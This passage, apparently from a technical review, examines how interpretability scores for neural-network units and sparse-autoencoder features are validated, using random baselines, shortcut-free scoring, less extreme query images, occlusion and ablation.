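Klindt and colleagues also ran their simulated image-choice test on an untrained network, where directions based on clusters of similar activations already scored higher than single neurons. At least part of these directions' advantage after training must therefore come from the images or the network's design, so the advantage alone is not evidence that the network learned to store features in superposition.

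Training changed which kind of resemblance predicted the responses. In the untrained network, the program did well by matching colours, but after training it did better by matching category labels. So a score that uses colour alone could miss what the network had learned.

### Language models with random weights

Researchers have taken this comparison further in language models, where the usual score measures how well an automated description of a direction predicts its activity in new text. In a version called fuzzing, a language model judges whether marked words in each text fit the description.

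In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on random versions of each model. One version used the model's weights from before training. Others replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread, either throughout the model or everywhere except in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words as they enter and leave the model.

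The team scored 100 directions from each autoencoder. The scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped. The random versions of the smallest models scored noticeably lower than the trained ones, so the problem is less serious for those models.

In a further control, the team replaced each word's embedding in a trained model with fresh random numbers every time the word appeared, so the same word was never represented consistently. Scores fell close to chance. A high score therefore requires words to affect the model consistently, but the model need not have learned anything about them.

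The random models' directions were simpler, and many responded to only one word or a few. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is higher when a direction's activation is spread over more words. A direction that fires only on "cat" has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of three bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, which fits the idea that later layers represent more abstract things, but it did not rise in the random models. Single words seem to be like colour in an untrained vision network, in that they are easy to recognise and the model does not have to learn them.

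The kind of data may also matter. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. They suggest that text already consists of rare, meaningful units, which a random network can pass along largely intact. A useful idea in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not appear in the data as such a unit.

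### Autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each direction is active, and a decoder, which holds the directions used to rebuild the activations. The team fixed either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest. In a milder version, called soft-frozen, each decoder direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

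For each kind of autoencoder, the researchers scored 200 directions from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The judge read a description of each direction and sorted 100 texts by whether they activated it, which half of them did. The judge was right 90% of the time for the fully trained autoencoder and 88% for the soft-frozen one, though the paper's summary gives the second figure as 87%.

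The soft-frozen directions are not very random, so this result does not show that random directions are almost as interpretable as learned ones. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, which is enough to give it a similarity of 0.6 with almost any feature. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen direction has almost no chance of matching a given feature exactly, but it can still move a long way towards one.

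The judge's task also depends mainly on the encoder, which determines which texts activate a direction. The soft-frozen autoencoder had a fully trained encoder, so the version with a random encoder is a better null model for this score. That version did much worse, with only about 30% of its directions scoring above 0.7. The image-choice test also depends mainly on the encoder, because its reference images depend on when a direction is active, not on how the decoder uses it.

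Korznikov and colleagues found small gaps on other measures too. When they used the single most informative direction to detect a concept, accuracy averaged 72% for the trained autoencoder and 69% for the best random version. But the trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 such comparisons, so the paper's word "match" is a little too strong. The researchers describe their results as a criticism of how autoencoders are evaluated and "not a verdict against SAEs".

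### The same controls on images

Korznikov and colleagues also compared trained and random autoencoders on CLIP, but only by looking at the images that activated each autoencoder's directions. In two of the four layers, some trained directions were clearer than random ones. In the other two, many trained directions were ambiguous, and the difference from random directions was not always obvious.

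In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) scored trained autoencoders, an untrained one and random activations, using photographs of birds and everyday scenes. One measure, the monosemanticity score, is based on how similar the images that activate a direction are. It barely changed without training. However, the team averaged it over whole autoencoders, while its inventors had designed it for single directions.

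Two other measures did fall sharply. One checks whether directions are active on photographs in which people marked an attribute, such as a striped belly. The other checks whether the matching directions respond when an image editor changes only that attribute. This second measure dropped almost to zero for both null models. The matching score still needs a baseline because a larger autoencoder has more chances to match an attribute by luck, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size.

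*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a small difference where Klotz and colleagues found hardly any. It applies the monosemanticity score to models that represent places on Earth as lists of numbers. Every trained autoencoder had a higher average score than versions with a random, fixed decoder. But the random versions reached 83–87% of the trained score, measured from the score of a feature that is equally active everywhere. If that feature scored 0.50 and the trained autoencoder 0.60, the random version would score about 0.585. The paper recommends reporting both baselines with the score.

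The monosemanticity score also depends on the model that compares the images. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) reports inflated scores with models whose representations mostly point in similar directions. Such a model gives even unrelated photographs similar representations, so a random set of photographs can score highly.

In Chiaburu and colleagues' measure, a language model works from captions of image patches. When they shuffled the captions as a control, the average correlation between predicted and real activations fell from 0.354 to −0.014, so the score depends on the content of the captions. The control did not include an untrained network or autoencoder, so it cannot show whether those would also score well.

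### Counting the marks

A judge can also score well for reasons unrelated to the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examines fuzzing scores stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of language-model features and their explanations. Each fuzzing run has twenty texts that activate a feature and five that do not.

The program that prepares the texts marks the words in each activating text that reach at least 30% of that text's highest activation. In the non-activating texts, it marks a fixed number of randomly chosen words. It bases that number on how many words in the activating texts are active at all, even weakly, so the non-activating texts usually have more marks. In runs on GPT-2, a small older language model, they averaged 3.6 marks, compared with 1.9 for the activating texts.

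A simple rule can therefore answer without reading the explanation or the text. It answers "no" if a text has the number of marks used for the inactive texts, and "yes" otherwise. Chen tested it on 500 features and 1,001 runs, using balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on active and inactive texts. The rule scored 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations.

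The rule has one advantage, because Chen gave it the number of marks in the inactive texts. Another rule infers this number from the run by treating the texts with the most marks as inactive. On 500 new features, this other rule scored 0.902, and the language models scored 0.844. On 27 runs with a newer model, Gemma, the difference was too uncertain to show which scored higher.

The language models do not seem to have been counting marks. When Chen gave active and inactive texts the same pattern of marks, the counting rule did no better than chance, while the score of one judge, a Llama model, changed by only 0.001. This shortcut probably did not inflate the model's original score, but nobody could have known that from the score alone.

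Chen proposes a standard with two conditions. Let *S* be the best score that any rule in a chosen set can reach without the explanation. A score is evidence about the explanation only if

score with the real explanation > *S*, and

score with a shuffled explanation ≤ *S*

The Neuronpedia scores fail the first condition. To show that a score can meet both, Chen prepared new texts without the shortcuts and asked Jev, a commercial model, to predict a feature's activation on each word. The correlation with the real activations was 0.331 with the right explanation and 0.013 with a shuffled one. Rules that relied only on a word's position scored close to zero. However, the strictness of the standard depends on which rules a researcher tests, and the researcher may not think of the best one.

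Chen did not show that published rankings of features or autoencoders are wrong. A shortcut that raises every score equally leaves the ranking unchanged. For 49 features, Jev's scores on the original texts and on the new ones had a rank correlation of 0.732. In one published comparison, a larger autoencoder beat a smaller one by 0.03, and removing the marking shortcut changed the gap by only 0.004. But the test for changed rankings was weak. When Chen planted a shortcut in about half of the features, the test failed to detect it in all 200 attempts.

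In the image-choice test, the reference images are the explanation. People scored close to chance without them, so they have no obvious way to choose from the query images alone. A program might still find a way, for example if the strong images for most units were busier than the weak ones. Showing people another unit's references would be the equivalent of a shuffled explanation. Colin and colleagues' control with mid-ranked images was similar, but it replaced only the strong references.

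### When an untrained unit deserves its score

A defender of interpretability scores could say that an untrained unit can deserve a high score. If a unit ranks photographs by how orange they are, anyone can see what it responds to and predict how it will rank new ones, so it is interpretable even though it didn't learn its feature. Heap and colleagues accept a similar point about random language models, which still do simple computations that an autoencoder might describe accurately.

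This is a good defence of claims about how easy a unit is to predict. A researcher can still say that people can tell which of two extreme images activates the orange unit more. Borowski and colleagues' comparison of photographs with feature visualisations also remains valid, because it tests which pictures help people more with the same unit, whether or not that unit learned its feature.

The reply does not defend the claim that a network has learned concepts like ours. A researcher making that claim would have to show that the trained network does better than its untrained version, or that its units respond to something the untrained units do not, as Klindt and colleagues did with category labels. The reply also does not show that an autoencoder has found the features a network uses, because an autoencoder can score well even on a random network, which has no useful skill for those features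 to support.

The reply also does not help with Chen's result. Whatever "interpretable" means, a researcher who uses a score to praise an explanation is claiming that the explanation made a difference. If a rule can score higher by counting marks, the score alone does not show that this claim is true.

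## Whether what the strongest images show holds for the rest of a unit's responses

The standard image-choice test covers a very small part of a unit's behaviour. The strong reference and query images together are the top 200 of the 1.28 million photographs in ImageNet's training set, or one in 6,400. A high score is direct evidence about those photographs and the 200 weakest. Anyone who takes it to show that people understand the unit is assuming that people could also predict the unit's responses to the other photographs.

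### Less extreme query images

Zimmermann and colleagues tested this assumption on ResNet-50 and on CLIP ResNet-50, a similar network trained on captioned images. They still took the reference images from the two ends of the ranking, but chose query images from closer to the middle.

| Version of the test | Source of the strong query image | Approximate rank among 1.28 million |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Very top | 181–200 |
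| Medium | 99th percentile | 12,800 |
| Hard | 95th percentile | 64,000 |
| Very hard | 85th percentile | 192,000 |

When people had photographs as references, their accuracy dropped sharply at the 99th percentile and kept falling as the test got harder. With feature visualisations, accuracy was already close to chance at the 99th percentile. Zimmermann and colleagues did not try visualisations on the harder versions because people had done poorly with them even on the standard test.

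Almost every unit became harder, but a unit's standard score poorly predicted how far its score would drop. Units that start higher may still tend to finish higher, but a researcher can't assume that a unit that scores 0.95 will remain easy. Because of a mistake, only 63 of the 80 units were the same at every level of difficulty, but accuracy fell just as quickly on those 63.

Taking the strong query image from the 99th percentile instead of the very top moves it more than sixty times further down the ranking, to about rank 12,800. ImageNet has about 1,300 training photographs in each of its thousand categories, so a perfect goldfish detector would have ranked all the goldfish long before that point. Neither query image would then show a goldfish, and a participant who had correctly identified the feature would have to guess, so the low score would not mean that the participant was wrong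 about goldfish. But if the unit still responded more to some of the remaining photographs than to others, "goldfish" would not explain why.

The harder versions also bring the two query images closer together in activation. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) found that people did better on a related task when the difference in activation was larger. Elimination probably becomes less useful too, because it depends on the weak query image resembling the weak references. In a control that Colin and colleagues ran, elimination was enough for 60% accuracy on ResNet-50, so some of the drop may come from losing this shortcut.

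Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder test was unfair. It would be unfair if a unit's highest activations formed a small peak, separate from the main one, for a different kind of response. The reference images would then come from the small peak and the query images from the main one, so the references would not help. The researchers plotted the activations of 15 randomly chosen units and found that each had a single peak that tapered off smoothly. They concluded that the harder query images probably belonged to the same kind of response as the standard ones.

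This is weak evidence, partly because the 15 units came from GoogLeNet, not from either of the networks in the harder test. A single peak can also contain two different groups. The heights of men and women, plotted together, can form one peak even though their averages differ. Similarly, a unit could respond strongly to one thing and moderately to another without any gap in its activations.

### Different images at different strengths

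Some units respond strongly to one kind of image and more weakly to another. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) divided the activation range of neuron 136, near the end of a ResNet-50, into eight equal bands and checked which categories of photograph fell into each. The neuron responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and less strongly to dogs and similar animals. Anyone who saw only the photographs that activate it most would call it a snow neuron, and would probably do very well on the standard test without learning about the dogs. Another neuron in the same layer responded to birds through most of its range, although the kind of bird changed with the strength of the response.

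Images of the supposed feature can also turn up far below a unit's strongest responses. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) describes a unit in AlexNet, an early image network, that looked like a detector for monarch butterflies. The images that activated it most strongly were mostly butterflies, but other butterfly photographs were spread across its whole range of activation, and 5.8% of them did not activate it at all.

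Weaker responses might not matter if they had little effect on the network's answers. To test this, Oikarinen and Weng set the activation of each neuron in ResNet-50 to zero, one neuron at a time. For each of 50,000 photographs, they recorded the change in the network's accuracy and in its loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. They combined the two changes into one number per photograph and added up the sizes of these numbers, starting with the photographs that activated the neuron most.

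| Photographs included, strongest first | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 photographs) | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% (100 photographs) | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% |

The top 15 photographs each matter almost nine times as much as an average photograph, so researchers have some reason to look at them first. But they are so few that they account for very little of what the neuron does. The standard image-choice test takes its strong images from an even smaller fraction of the ranking. The calculation counts both harmful and helpful effects, so it measures how much a neuron changes the network's performance, not how useful the neuron is.

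Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. The predicted activation for an image *x* is

*s*(*x*) = *w*₁P(*c*₁ | *x*) + *w*₂P(*c*₂ | *x*) + …

P(*c* | *x*) is the probability that image *x* shows concept *c*, taken from either human labels or the image-text model SigLIP. A program chooses up to ten concepts and sets their weights to fit the neuron's activations across their whole range. The description of neuron 136 begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled and later includes dogs.

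The researchers then used these descriptions to predict activations on 10,000 new photographs. For the last group of layers in ResNet-50, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method, which described only the strongest responses, and 0.12 for Network Dissection. Even 0.38 is not high, because the descriptions account for only about 14% of the variation in a typical neuron's activation.

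In a stricter test, Oikarinen and Weng replaced each neuron's activation with the predicted one and measured how well this preserved the network's outputs. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting the neuron's average activation scores 0. The weighted sums scored 0.07, and no earlier method scored much above 0.02. Describing a neuron's whole range of activations is clearly better than describing only the strongest ones, but neither comes close to predicting activations well enough to replace the neuron.

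### Exemplars from a single collection

The strongest images also depend on which images the researcher searched. The experiment that Sharkey and colleagues cite shows how much this can matter. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the language model BERT and looked for the sentences that most activated particular neurons in its final layer.

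Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear but different meaning in each collection. Among questions from Quora, the strongest examples were about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, they began with a date and described a historical event. In novels, they described someone taking out an object, such as a business card from a pocket.

Other neurons behaved similarly. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were those that activated a direction most strongly or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single neurons, compared with 14% of the sets of randomly selected sentences. Across the four collections, the researchers counted an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron. The annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets for random directions, which nobody would expect to have a meaning of their own.

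Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by how BERT arranges sentences. It gives similar sentences similar representations, so the sentences that lie furthest in any direction are often close together and have something in common. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the furthest sentences in one collection have little in common with those in another. The annotators may also have imagined some of the patterns, since some annotators found patterns far more readily than others did.

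Some neurons did have a more stable relationship with the text's content. The researchers checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation increased. This was true of roughly a quarter of neuron-word pairs in any one collection. It was true in all four collections for about 2% of pairs, far more than chance would produce. The sentences that activated a neuron most strongly would not, on their own, have shown which relationships were stable.

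In the image-choice test, the reference and query images all come from ImageNet. A pattern that exists only in ImageNet therefore helps participants as much as one that holds everywhere, and the score cannot show which kind they used. For example, a unit might respond to handwriting. ImageNet has a category for envelopes, so the photographs that activate the unit most strongly might nearly all show envelopes, and a participant who thought it detected envelopes would keep choosing correctly. Testing the unit on scanned letters and school notebooks would show that this was wrong.

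The BERT result may not carry over fully to image networks, which Bolukbasi and colleagues left to future work. It seems fair to judge a network on ImageNet if it learned only from ImageNet and will only ever see similar photographs. That reasoning does not apply to the two CLIP networks in the 2023 study, which learned from a different collection. Participants still saw only ImageNet photographs for those networks' units. A researcher could test for the problem by keeping the ImageNet references and taking the query images from another collection.

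### Ideas that are too broad or too narrow

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, suspect that the BERT illusion also arose because the annotators looked only at strongly activating sentences. They illustrate what can go wrong with a neuron that responds to pets. The test images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron is active on the first three.

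They score four descriptions of this neuron. Recall is the share of activating images that fit the description. Precision is the share of images fitting the description that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU), the measure of overlap that Network Dissection uses, is the number of images that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one.

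| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall alone does not distinguish "pet" from "animal", because every image that activates the neuron shows an animal, and precision alone does not distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat". Only "pet" gets a perfect IoU, which combines recall and precision.

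Participants in the image-choice test can make the same mistakes. If the experimenter draws the query images at random, as in the stripes-and-grass example, a participant's expected score is

½ + ½(*r* − *f*)

Here *r*, the recall, is the share of strong images that fit the participant's idea of the feature, and *f* is the share of weak images that fit it. Suppose a collection of 10,000 photographs includes 60 of dogs, 40 of cats and 300 of other animals, and a unit is active only on the dogs and cats.

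| Participant's idea | Recall | Precision | IoU | Expected image-choice score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | 80.0% |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Animal | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 98.5% |

The participant who thinks of "animal" loses only 1.5 percentage points, although three quarters of the animals do not activate the unit. The weak query image is nearly always something like a car or a bowl, so the participant rarely has a chance to make a mistake.

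Thinking of "dog" leads to more wrong choices here, because the strong query image is often a cat. But the standard test uses only the strongest images, which might all be dogs if the unit responded slightly more to dogs than to cats. "Dog" would then score 100% too. Query images from lower in the ranking would include cats and reveal the mistake, which is a good reason to run the harder versions even though their scores are difficult to interpret.

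Oikarinen and colleagues classify the 2023 image-choice test as roughly measuring AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a description ranks a random activating image above a random non-activating one, with ties counting as half. The last column of the table gives exactly this probability. The real test matches AUC less closely, because participants never write a description and the experimenter does not draw the images at random.

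They ran two tests on AUC and 17 other metrics. The missing labels test starts with the correct concept and removes the label from about half of the images that have it, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra labels test adds the label to random images until about twice as many have it, which makes the concept too broad. A good metric should give a lower score after either change. To pass, a metric's score had to drop noticeably for more than 90% of neurons, both in simulations and on average across eight sets of real units.

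AUC passed the missing labels test. It failed the extra labels test because most concepts are rare. If a concept appears in one image in 1,000, doubling its labels adds only about one wrong label for every 1,000 other images. An AUC of 1 then falls by 0.0005, less than the 0.001 that Oikarinen and colleagues count as a noticeable change. IoU, by contrast, falls from 1 to 0.5 however rare the concept is.

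Five metrics passed both checks:

- IoU
- F1 score, which also combines recall and precision
- the area under the precision-recall curve
- correlation
- cosine similarity

Correlation failed the extra labels test when half of the sample was a neuron's strongest inputs and the other half was random. Some well-known studies of language models sample inputs this way. Relying on the strongest inputs can therefore make an otherwise working metric fail.

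Passing both checks does not prove that a metric is good. Oikarinen and colleagues do not call the metrics that failed worthless, but they advise against using any one of them alone. They also explain that researchers have so often measured only recall because it requires people to label only the strongest images. Measuring precision takes far more labelling because it depends on images from the rest of the range, most of which do not show the concept.

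### When the top of the range is unrelated to the rest

With access to a network, someone can make a feature visualisation show something entirely unrelated to what a unit does. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualisation shows a doughnut. They started with a feather unit *F* and a doughnut unit *D* in GoogLeNet and added a small classifier *E*, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. They then connected three new units:

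*B* = max(0, *D* − *kE*)

*C* = max(0, *F* + *kE* − *k*)

*A* = *B* + *C*

The constant *k* is larger than any activation of *D* or *F*. For a photograph, *E* is 1, so *B* is zero and *A* equals *F*, the feather unit. For a synthetic image, *E* is 0, so *C* is zero and *A* equals *D*, the doughnut unit. Feature visualisation starts from random noise, so the classifier labels the image as synthetic at every step, and the final visualisation shows a doughnut.

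The researchers did this for every unit in the last layer, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a different method, they made all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 produce nearly the same visualisation without changing the network's accuracy. Visualisations usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does, so the parts this method adds can stay inactive until the activation exceeds the range that photographs produce.

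Geirhos and colleagues also examined an ordinary GoogLeNet that nobody had tampered with. They compared how photographs and visualisations of the same category activated each layer. Through the first two thirds of the network, the activations for a cat visualisation differed from those for a cat photograph about as much as the activations for a photograph of a flower or a pizza did. The similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference in the early layers is unsurprising because visualisations have strange colours and textures, but the researchers expected more agreement in the middle layers, where units are supposed to respond to parts of objects. They recommend using visualisations to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis about it.

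They also proved that the problem isn't limited to current visualisation methods. For almost any unit, there is another possible unit with the same most and least activating images, and the same activations for both, that responds differently to images in between. Someone who knows only those two images and their activations therefore can't guarantee a correct prediction, even of whether a new image's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

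People nevertheless beat chance with visualisations in the experiments by Borowski and colleagues. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction, because the theorem rules out a guarantee of success but still allows success on particular units. Trained networks may happen to contain many units that behave as people expect, but people cannot know in advance which ones do. The researchers did find a hint, in that units whose responses changed more nearly linearly as a program altered an image tended to be easier for people, with a correlation of 0.36 across 84 units.

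Natural exemplars avoid one of these problems because they are photographs. The network processes them as it does any other photograph, so they would pass the check that the visualisations failed. Neither the doughnut trick nor the difference between the layers is a reason to distrust the photographs in the image-choice test.

The theorem does apply to exemplars. Two units can have the same ten strongest photographs and respond differently to everything else. Geirhos and colleagues add that someone could alter a network so that a unit's strongest photographs are misleading, and they cite a 2024 study that manipulated such photographs. An altered unit could respond to feathers over most of its range but to something unrelated in the top 5%. People could do very well on this unit in the standard test, because the strong references and the strong query image would all come from that top 5%.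 They would probably start to fail if the query images came from the 85th percentile.

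## Whether people who choose correctly can predict the effect of a change

Less extreme query images make the image-choice test harder, but participants still only compare photographs and never have to predict the effect of changing one. Someone who understands that a unit responds to feathers should be able to say what covering the feathers would do to its activation.

Researchers can study what in an image makes a unit fire by changing the image, and what the unit makes the network do by changing the unit. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, borrow two terms from neuroscience for these causal relationships. A unit's receptive field is what it is sensitive to in the input, and its projective field is its effect on the output. Questions about both belong to the intervention level of Judea Pearl's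 scheme, but answering one doesn't answer the other.

### Covering part of a photograph

Several of the researchers behind the image-choice test studied the first question in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* The participants were 323 crowd workers and two of the paper's authors, who took part as experts.

Each trial starts with a photograph that strongly activates a unit in GoogLeNet. A program covers a square of 90 by 90 pixels, about a sixth of the image, with a flat patch in the average colour of the pixels underneath. It finds the patch position that leaves the unit's activation lowest and the one that leaves it highest. The participant sees both versions and has to pick the one that activates the unit more. For a feather unit, one patch might cover a bird's wing and the other a piece of sky.

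The study covered 18 units, two from each of nine layers. Fifty crowd workers who passed the quality checks saw each of these kinds of reference:

- nine feature visualisations
- nine natural photographs
- five photographs and four visualisations
- nine photographs, blurred except for the patch that matters most to the unit
- no reference images

People scored 60% with no references, 67% with feature visualisations (68% according to the paper's summary), and 66% to 67% with the three other kinds of reference. All four kinds raised scores by a statistically significant amount, but none was significantly better than another. The experts, who had designed the task, scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers, so carelessness or confusion doesn't explain the low scores.

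Researchers had hoped that feature visualisation would isolate what drives a unit, so this result was another disappointment. Even the blurred photographs, which pointed people directly to the most important part of each image, gave no extra help.

### What people could guess without references

The score of 60% without references shows that people can often guess which patch matters. The researchers tried four simple strategies that use no information about the unit:

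- **Centre:** choose the version whose patch is further from the middle of the image.
- **Main object:** choose the version that leaves more of the main object visible.
- **Contrast:** choose the version whose patch covers the more uniform area, such as blue sky.
- **Saliency:** choose the version whose patch covers the area people are less likely to look at, according to a program that predicts eye movements.

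The main-object and contrast strategies did best, at 63% each, only about four points below people who had seen references. Three authors judged which object was the main one. In about a third of the trials there was no clear answer, so coin flips replaced their choices. The main-object strategy's 63% is the average of their three scores. Taking a majority vote of the three instead gives 70%, higher than the crowd workers' average with any kind of reference. Assuming that every unit responds to the main object therefore works about as well as studying nine images of what the unit responds to.

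Participants may have relied on something like saliency, guessing that the eye-catching part of a photograph should stay visible. Of the strategies the researchers could compare with people's individual choices, saliency agreed with them most, although the agreement was moderate at best. The guess is sensible because GoogLeNet learned to name the objects in photographs.

### The same units in the image-choice test

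The researchers also repeated the image-choice test online, with 260 people and nine of the 18 units. The figure without references comes from the earlier laboratory study.

| Reference images | Image-choice test | Occlusion test |
|---|---|---|
| None | close to 50% | 60% |
| Feature visualisations | 65% | 67% |
| Natural photographs | 84% | 66–67% |

If people either know the answer or guess, those who saw photographs knew the answer on 68% of the image-choice trials. In the occlusion test, a score of 67% means they knew it on 34% of trials. They would have known it on 20% without any references, so the references made the difference on about 14% of trials.

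This doesn't prove that people who pass the image-choice test have no idea what makes the unit fire, because the occlusion task is harder. Both query images are copies of the same photograph, and the patches covering parts of them can overlap. The two copies sometimes activate the unit almost equally, and participants have no weakly activating reference images to help them choose by elimination. Some units were still easy, including one that seemed to respond to yellow and black.

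Photographs beat visualisations by 19 points in the image-choice test but had no advantage in the occlusion test. The difference in difficulty between the tests doesn't easily explain this change. Photographs may have lost their advantage because they mostly help people recognise which whole images belong together, which is of little use for deciding which part of an image matters.

A patch this large can also hide several things at once. Covering a bird's wing hides feathers and a good part of the bird, so someone who thinks the unit detects birds will often make the same prediction as someone who thinks it detects feathers. The researchers acknowledge that the patch's fixed size and shape limit its precision.

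### Finer changes to the image

In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) looked for a more precise way to find out what makes a feature fire in vision transformers. Each patch's representation in these networks also draws on the rest of the image, so the patch where a feature is most active may not contain what caused it to fire. One feature seemed to respond to an open mouth, but it also needed eyes and a nose, so "roaring face" was a better description. When the researchers inserted patches into an image one after another, the patches that their method had traced as causes restored the feature's activation more effectively than the most active patches did.

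In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) raise or lower one autoencoder direction in a vision model, then show the result with a decoder, a network that turns representations back into images. In one example, the photographs that activated a direction most strongly suggested that it was related to pale tail feathers, but it could also have been related to the tail's pose or to flight. Raising the direction turned the tail white, which supported the colour explanation.

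They then ran a version of the image-choice test with GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model that accepts images, as the participant. Each pair of query images looked similar to the vision model overall but differed greatly in how much they activated the direction. These are the results for the vision model DINOv3 on two collections:

| Evidence given to the language model | Bird photographs | ImageNet |
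|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Strong images | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Strong images and edited pictures | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| Strong and weak images | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong images, weak images and edited pictures | 74.8% | 76.2% |

Across four collections and two vision models, adding edited pictures to the strong and weak images improved accuracy in seven of eight cases, but never by more than 1.8 points. On the bird photographs, the weak images helped much more than the edits did. Either seeing the effect of a change adds little to a prediction of this kind, or these edits are not reliable enough. Some evidence supports the second explanation, since changing a direction moved its measured activation the intended way only 64.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

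*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes giving an empty image to a model that handles both images and text, activating one feature and asking the model what it sees. Combining this method with the images that activate the feature most strongly produced better descriptions on four measures.

### What happens when researchers remove a unit

For the second question, researchers often switch a unit off and see what the network gets wrong. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used this method, called ablation, to test whether units that respond mainly to one category matter more than others. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

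(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the category it responds to most, and μ_rest is its average for all other categories. A unit that averages 9 on zebras and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8.

Morcos and colleagues found that removing highly selective units, which look easy to interpret, did no more damage than removing other units. In a network that read handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In one that classified small photographs, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. On ImageNet, removing selective units was also no more harmful than removing others. They warn that they measured selectivity for categories, not for features such as stripes, so the result may not apply to units that are selective for such features.

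Measuring only the effect on overall accuracy can also hide what a unit does. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that each unit tends to matter for a few categories, more so than a random direction does, but that units and random directions differ little in their effect on overall accuracy.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They ranked the 512 units in its last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced the network's ability to recognise ski resorts. The four units with the largest effect matched the labels snow, mountain, house and tree.

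| Units removed | Telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance 50%) | Classifying all scenes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

So the network recognised ski resorts largely using a few units with sensible labels. The researchers chose these units because removing them hurt the network's performance, and only then looked at their labels, so the example alone doesn't show that clearly labelled units usually matter. But they also found that units important to more kinds of scene matched labelled concepts more closely. This is good evidence that what a unit detects is connected to what it does, although it comes from Network Dissection's score and not from people's choices between images.

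Melander and colleagues point out that activation alone cannot show whether a unit makes the network's final answer more or less likely, since even a unit that fires strongly may make it less likely. They calculated each unit's contribution to the answer in ResNet-50, which takes into account both how active the unit is and how the answer depends on it. They had to remove fewer units to destroy the network's ability to recognise a category when they chose the units by contribution than when they chose them by activation.

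### Descriptions that predict activation but not behaviour

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) examined both what neurons in language models detect and what they do. The researchers took 300 of GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL, all of which had scored at least 0.8 for predicting the neurons' activations, and tested them on new sentences. Only 64% of the examples that fitted a description activated the neuron, and only 50% of the examples that activated the neuron fitted its description.

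They then tested whether the model used the neurons to represent the described concept. For example, a model might complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a group of neurons represents the year, copying their activations from a sentence about 2000 into this one should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. The exception was numbers, where neurons chosen by their descriptions did somewhat better.

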